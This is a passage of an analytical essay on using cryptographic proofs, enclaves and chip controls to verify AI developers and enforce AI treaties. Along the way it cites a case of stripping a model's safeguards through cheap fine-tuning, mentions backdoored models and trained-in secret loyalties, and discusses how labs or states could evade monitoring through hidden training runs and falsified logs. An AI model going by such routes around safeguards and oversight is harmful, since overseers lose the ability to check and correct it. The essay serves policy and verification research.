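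The arithmetic supports him. By the usual estimate for the best known factoring method, a 1,024-bit key takes about 7 million times as much work to break as a 512-bit key, but its owner's decryption time is only about eight times as long. Doubling the length again multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion and the owner's by another eight. May quoted Hughes's saying, "Crypto is economics". Researchers factored a 512-bit key in 1999, and users moved to longer ones.

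The argument assumes that factoring stays hard. In *The Cryptopocalypse* (Schneier on Security), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier agreed that lengthening keys had so far been trivially easy, but he worried more about a rare mathematical advance that would make long keys useless. Proof systems that commit to data with Merkle trees depend on hash functions instead of factoring, so that advance would not break them.

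May also admitted that physical security was the weak link. His Macs saved every keystroke to a file, so anyone who got the file could read the passphrase protecting his encrypted mail. In *Afterword by Matt Blaze*, the closing essay of a well-known textbook, the cryptographer warned readers not to mistake the difficulty of breaking a cipher for the security of a whole system. An attacker can also plant a virus, exploit a software bug, or blackmail whoever holds the key.

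The cypherpunk text *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* listed two tools of AI verification, zero-knowledge proofs and tamper-proof boxes, among the technologies that would make transactions untraceable. May (1996), who wrote the manifesto, dates it to 1988, three years after the first paper on zero-knowledge proofs. He conceded that many of the state's objections would be valid, because people would use the same tools for spying, extortion and even assassination markets. He also predicted that cryptography would cut down the "barbed wire around intellectual property", whereas AI developers want these tools so that they can satisfy an inspector while protecting their most valuable intellectual property.

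### Buterin's extension to AI

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, starts from the fear that AI will remove the old limits on central power. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot could not watch everyone, because he had to rely on local officials who did not always carry out his wishes. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, and AI could overcome the limits of human attention by reading everything that surveillance collects. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar technology would let five people control a country.

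Buterin's answer is defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that protect people. According to CryptoRank, he wants to shift the balance towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. He is less confident than the cypherpunks that this shift will happen by itself. May thought that the spread of cryptography would soon be "essentially unstoppable", while Buterin points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it.

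In January 2025 Buterin reviewed the programme's first year in an essay that ChainCatcher republished. He reported that governments had begun to use succinct zero-knowledge proofs to verify people's identities. Erdscribe summarises the agenda he set out for AI in 2026:

- People would run models on their own computers where they can.
- They would pay for other models without linking one request to the next, as in the scheme he proposed with Crapis.
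- Researchers would keep improving cryptographic privacy for AI.
- The user's own software would check proofs and enclave attestations.

The last item would deal with a weakness in services like Google's, where the company compares the measurements itself.

Buterin (2023) argues in *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* that high transaction fees were the main cause of Ethereum's drift away from its original ideals. When a transaction costs more than 100 dollars, he writes, only gamblers are still willing to use the network. He thought then that zero-knowledge proofs were just becoming usable in consumer products. Proving a language model's answer takes far more computation than the proofs in those products, so cost could keep it out of ordinary use in the same way.

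He is also uneasy about slowing AI down, because people whom new medicine could have saved would die during a long delay. But when he polled readers on whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, they overwhelmingly chose the delay for each of the three possible monopolists he named.

### Testing the argument on AI developers

The cypherpunk argument has four premises:

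1. Protecting a message costs its owner little, and breaking the protection takes more computing than any attacker has.
2. People who want the protection can apply it themselves, without anyone's permission.
3. The protection covers what they care about.
4. The attacker has no cheaper way around it.

Encryption helps whoever holds the secret. It helped the cypherpunks, who were weak parties with secrets, but in AI oversight the lab holds the secret and the weaker party is usually the inspector. Encryption on its own therefore helps the lab hide its weights from inspectors. A cryptographic proof helps the inspector because it is hard to forge and easy to check.

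The advantage in computing carries over. Suppose a lab had a million GPUs, each trying a billion forged proofs a second for a hundred years. If each attempt succeeded with the error probability Solberg estimates for Sable, about 2⁻¹⁰³, the lab would have roughly a one in three million chance of producing even one valid forgery. Checking a proof takes seconds on an ordinary processor, so a small charity could check a claim by a company worth a trillion dollars, and the company could not use its wealth to fake the result. May's advantage also lasts, since a designer can make proofs harder to forge with little extra work for the verifier.

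However, the company being checked bears the cost of proving. May's encryptor uses a little computing and gets the secrecy he wants, whereas a provider uses many times more GPU time on a proof than on the text it covers, and gains only other people's trust. Even proving a small sample would put an honest company at a disadvantage against a rival that skips the proofs, unless customers pay for them or the law requires them. If proving became ten times cheaper, the provider could prove ten times as many requests for the same money, which would expose much rarer cheating.

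The two cases differ most in whether the defender needs permission. Anyone can encrypt a message to a willing correspondent, but only someone with a model's weights can prove something about them. If a lab refuses to produce proofs, no amount of computing by the verifier can replace its cooperation. The verifier needs a law, a contract or a treaty, and these work only where somebody can enforce them. The limits of enforcement, which Hughes counted on to protect people who encrypt, also protect a lab that doesn't want to prove anything.

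Cheap proofs could put pressure on a lab that refuses to provide them, even without a law. Suppose ten companies sell similar services and proving costs nothing. The honest ones have a reason to attach proofs, because customers cannot otherwise tell them from cheats. Once most companies do, customers will suspect the rest. If proving is expensive, however, an honest company can refuse simply to save money, so customers learn little from a refusal. Anthropic released FlashProve as a research prototype, so it does not yet show that a lab would accept the cost in a commercial service. If a leading lab attached proofs to its paid answers and its rivals followed, market pressure would look much more promising. If customers ignored the proofs, regulators would probably have to require them.

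The third premise, that the protection covers what people care about, also fails for AI. Encryption covers the whole of a letter, but a proof covers only one statement. The danger may lie elsewhere, in undeclared computation or in another model that the lab never committed to. The model that the proof covers may also be harmful, since a valid proof could accompany correct instructions for making a nerve agent or an answer from a model with an undetectable backdoor.

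Attackers can also get around a proof cheaply. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. Someone who has an open model's weights can run an altered copy on a private machine and has no reason to produce proofs. The attacker has the advantage in this case because removing a safeguard costs far less than training a model to have it. Cryptography can detect the altered model if someone tries to sell it as the original, but it cannot stop its owner from using it.

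### Monitoring without mass surveillance

The engineer Eric Drexler is more hopeful about what these tools can do together. In *Security without Dystopia*, he argues that the supposed choice between invasive surveillance and vulnerability to attack is false, because a monitoring system need not give people the raw information it collects. Structured transparency, the framework that Trask and colleagues described in 2020, would let designers control what information leaves the system and who may ask for more.

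His example is a system that searches for people planning bombings or biological attacks:

1. AI programs inside a secure boundary read large amounts of personal data and follow any clue they find.
2. They may report only specific signs of a threat, without the data that led them there.
3. Investigators can ask a limited number of questions, each tied to a case.
4. Strong evidence unlocks more information, much as a court issues a subpoena.

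Access can expire after a set time, and sensitive requests can require keys from several people. Drexler also points to arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites and see into silos by satellite. Each side could show that it was complying with an agreement without revealing its other secrets.

The limit on questions is the main safeguard against mass surveillance. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100 million are planning attacks, and investigators may open 1,000 files a year. They would need 100,000 years to read everyone's file. But the limit also slows legitimate investigations. If the AI flags 90 of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, it produces about 10,000 false alerts. If investigators cannot tell the alerts apart, they could follow up only about one in ten and would find about nine plotters a year.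 They could find more only with a more accurate program or permission to open more files.

A government could also abuse its power to grant permission. In a crisis, it could raise the limit from 1,000 files to a million, and the system would enforce the new limit just as it did the old one. Shared keys help only if the keyholders are willing to refuse. An agency that supplies the data could also keep its own copy outside the system, where no limit applies.

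Drexler acknowledges that complexity, reliability and trust become harder problems as such systems grow. The arms-control examples avoided some of these problems, because a satellite photograph of a silo does not depend on software that the other side installed. A search through millions of records would depend on such software, and in practice it would have to run in an enclave, which would have the weaknesses that researchers have exposed since 2025.

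Drexler's case would be much stronger if an enclave withstood attacks by a well-funded team with physical access, plenty of time and freedom to publish its results. Lucid Computing's testbed could provide such evidence for AI data centres. A case in which key holders successfully refused a government request would also help. Without both kinds of evidence, his design is most convincing where people already trust whoever keeps the data and mainly want to limit what everyone else sees.

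### Cryptography as one layer among several

Researchers who design checks for international agreements usually give cryptography a smaller role. Three of the RAND-led team's six approaches rely on people, and Cankaya's inspection system keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback. Gomes matches five threats, including the removal of safeguards and sanctions evasion, with four layers of defence: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. No layer covers everything. For example, secure chips can limit what a program does but do not make anyone accountable for it, and the threat of a lawsuit may restrain a company but not a criminal.

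On this view, a treaty cannot be based on proofs because the most serious violation is a secret training run in an undeclared building. A state that expects inspectors to find such a run only by luck gains little by forging a proof about its declared data centres, so improving those proofs does little to deter the secret run.

A cryptographer could reply that proofs add protection the other layers lack, because they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agreement relies on three checks, each with a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the cheating state has corrupted all three. If the checks are otherwise independent, the chance that they all miss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30 per cent. Adding a fourth check that the state could corrupt along with the rest reduces this to 25 per cent. Adding one with the same 50 per cent miss rate that the state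 cannot corrupt instead reduces it to 15 per cent.

This supports using proofs for declared work, where a bribed guard or a false chip signature cannot make a false statement pass. It does not help with a hidden site, which the fourth check would always miss. The proofs would also have to cover training, and proving the training of frontier models is still only a research plan.

An exercise could test how much cryptography adds to other verification methods. One team would hide forbidden training in a working data centre by falsifying some logs and leaving some jobs out of them. A second team would search for it using network taps, power readings and interviews, first without cryptographic proofs and then with them. Designers would have a reason to pay for the proofs if they exposed falsified work that the other methods had missed. If the second team found the same violations either way,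 the money would be better spent on recomputation in a sealed room. The results would also show which layers of verification fail together, which current estimates cannot settle.

### Conduct, and questions nobody thought to ask

*AI 2040* proposes an agreement between the United States and China that does not depend on good faith. It would place each country's newest computers where the other can reach them, so a country that broke the deal would risk losing the machines it needed to profit from cheating. Some critics accept that this makes cheating hard to hide, but think the weak point is the people who interpret the evidence. An official has to decide whether an odd power reading comes from a faulty meter or a secret project, and whether a company's argument that its model is safe is sound.

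The plan's own examples of failure support this criticism. Regulators defer to the companies they supervise, leaders underestimate risks because they want their projects to succeed, and one leader decides it is time to race ahead. In these cases the monitoring works, but people explain away its findings. The critics concede that the threat of losing the computers gives leaders a strong reason not to break the deal openly, but they argue that it does little to make anyone interpret ambiguous evidence honestly.

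Cryptography can leave officials less to interpret. If a company's published fingerprint of a model does not match the weights in its data centre, anyone can repeat the check, so a sympathetic regulator cannot quietly dismiss the mismatch as a matter of opinion. An automatic public record of failed checks would also make them harder to hide. But these methods work best on questions that already have exact answers. People still have to judge whether a model's safety test was demanding enough or whether a safety argument is missing something.

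States could rehearse their responses to apparent violations before any agreement depends on them. Organisers could secretly include real violations and harmless faults in a monitoring exercise, then record what officials did with each alert. If officials acted on clear failures of cryptographic checks but dismissed ambiguous sensor readings, this would support replacing sensors with proofs where possible. If they explained away the clear failures too, better evidence would not solve the problem, and the agreement would need penalties that took effect without a leader's decision.

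An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a different difficulty on the blog Planned Obsolescence. While preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to tell companies in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

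A proof is even more rigid than a questionnaire because it covers only one exact statement, which will leave out any danger that nobody thought of. For this reason the METR author favours the part of *AI 2040* called total research transparency, under which anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher sees and run the same experiments. Outsiders could investigate whatever looked strange, and a company would find it much harder to train secret loyalties into a model that an army might use.

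The author also gives the main reasons to doubt that this will happen. Companies would lose their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Outside organisations would probably audit the companies instead, and the author especially favours embedding evaluators in them.

Cryptography would still be useful under total transparency, because the plan keeps customers' data and the weights secret, even from the researchers who work on the weights. Openness would help most with choosing what to check. Outsiders who had read the training code could write better statements to prove, and the proofs could then show that the code had produced the weights in use, without anyone copying the secret files. The two approaches conflict only if a company uses a few narrow proofs as a reason to refuse wider access. A trial could show how often this matters by giving one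 team only proofs and test results and another the full research record, then comparing the problems each finds.

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader argued that openly published research would probably lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Monitoring large data centres would then be useless, and so would proofs, because nobody could find the machines that should be producing them. He wanted penalties for spreading new results. Other participants answered that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. One of them estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing.

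The dispute depends on how much computing is needed to reach a given level of ability, which can be measured. Inspectors could continue to concentrate on a limited number of buildings if the best models kept needing tens of thousands of chips, but monitoring would have to cover far more of society if small laboratories began to match those models with a few hundred.

### Who controls the chips and the lists

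May imagined tamper-proof boxes that would protect their users from the state. In a chip that runs only approved software, the same technology works against the user, because someone else controls the chip's secrets and rules. The people who maintain the list of approved models decide what the owner may run, and the chip maker decides whose hardware to sign as genuine. A government that controlled both the list and the signing could shut out a competitor, a foreign university or a political opponent, and describe each refusal as a safety measure.

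The present distribution of computing makes this a practical worry. According to figures Gomes collects, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China has about 15 per cent. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer GPUs. Countries without such hardware often depend on models whose weights anyone can download. A list that excluded those models would leave those countries buying access from a few American or Chinese companies. Gomes warns that people who lose legal access may also turn to smuggled chips or unmonitored services. The US Department of Justice broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

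Supporters of verification can reply that going without it may concentrate power more than verification would. The METR author notes that if AI improves fast enough, a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming one. The company or state in the lead could then do as it liked, and everyone else would have to accept its assurances. Inspection that applies only to very large sites would constrain a few powerful organisations without affecting hospitals, universities or people with laptops.

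The design of the controls can also limit favouritism. In his 2025 essay, Buterin prefers to make people legally liable for harm, but he describes a stronger measure in case liability proves insufficient. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by withholding permission. The signatures would not name any particular chip, so nobody could use them to switch off one owner's chips and spare another's.

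This removes the power to pick victims, but it leaves three organisations with great power over everyone. If all three signatures are required, any one body can stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, or threaten to do so to win another dispute. If two are enough, no single body has a veto, so one that sees a real danger cannot stop the other two. A larger group with a higher required majority would make both problems less likely but would slow emergency decisions.

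Someone also has to trust the part of the chip that checks the signatures. Publishing its design would help, but only to a limited extent, as the hardware designer Andrew Huang explains in bunnie studios' *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem*. He and a colleague built a laptop with openly published circuit boards, which made him more aware of how little he could trust. He found that no modern computer could start without several pieces of secret software.

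Evidence about institutions would matter as much here as evidence about hardware. The worry would be less pressing if a registry admitted a rival country's model, or complied after losing an appeal. It would also be less pressing if engineers from each of two rival states had inspected the same security processor and failed to break it. If a registry quietly grew from covering a few dangerous systems to covering every model above some modest size, that would confirm the critics' fears.

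Proofs that take less computation to produce could reduce the need for attested chips in commercial services. A customer can check a proof without knowing which company made the provider's chip, so nobody needs to keep a list of genuine chips. She still needs a trustworthy fingerprint for the model, but several independent registries could publish it, and none of them could switch off her computer. A treaty that limits training would still need hardware controls, because proofs cannot reveal a hidden data centre.
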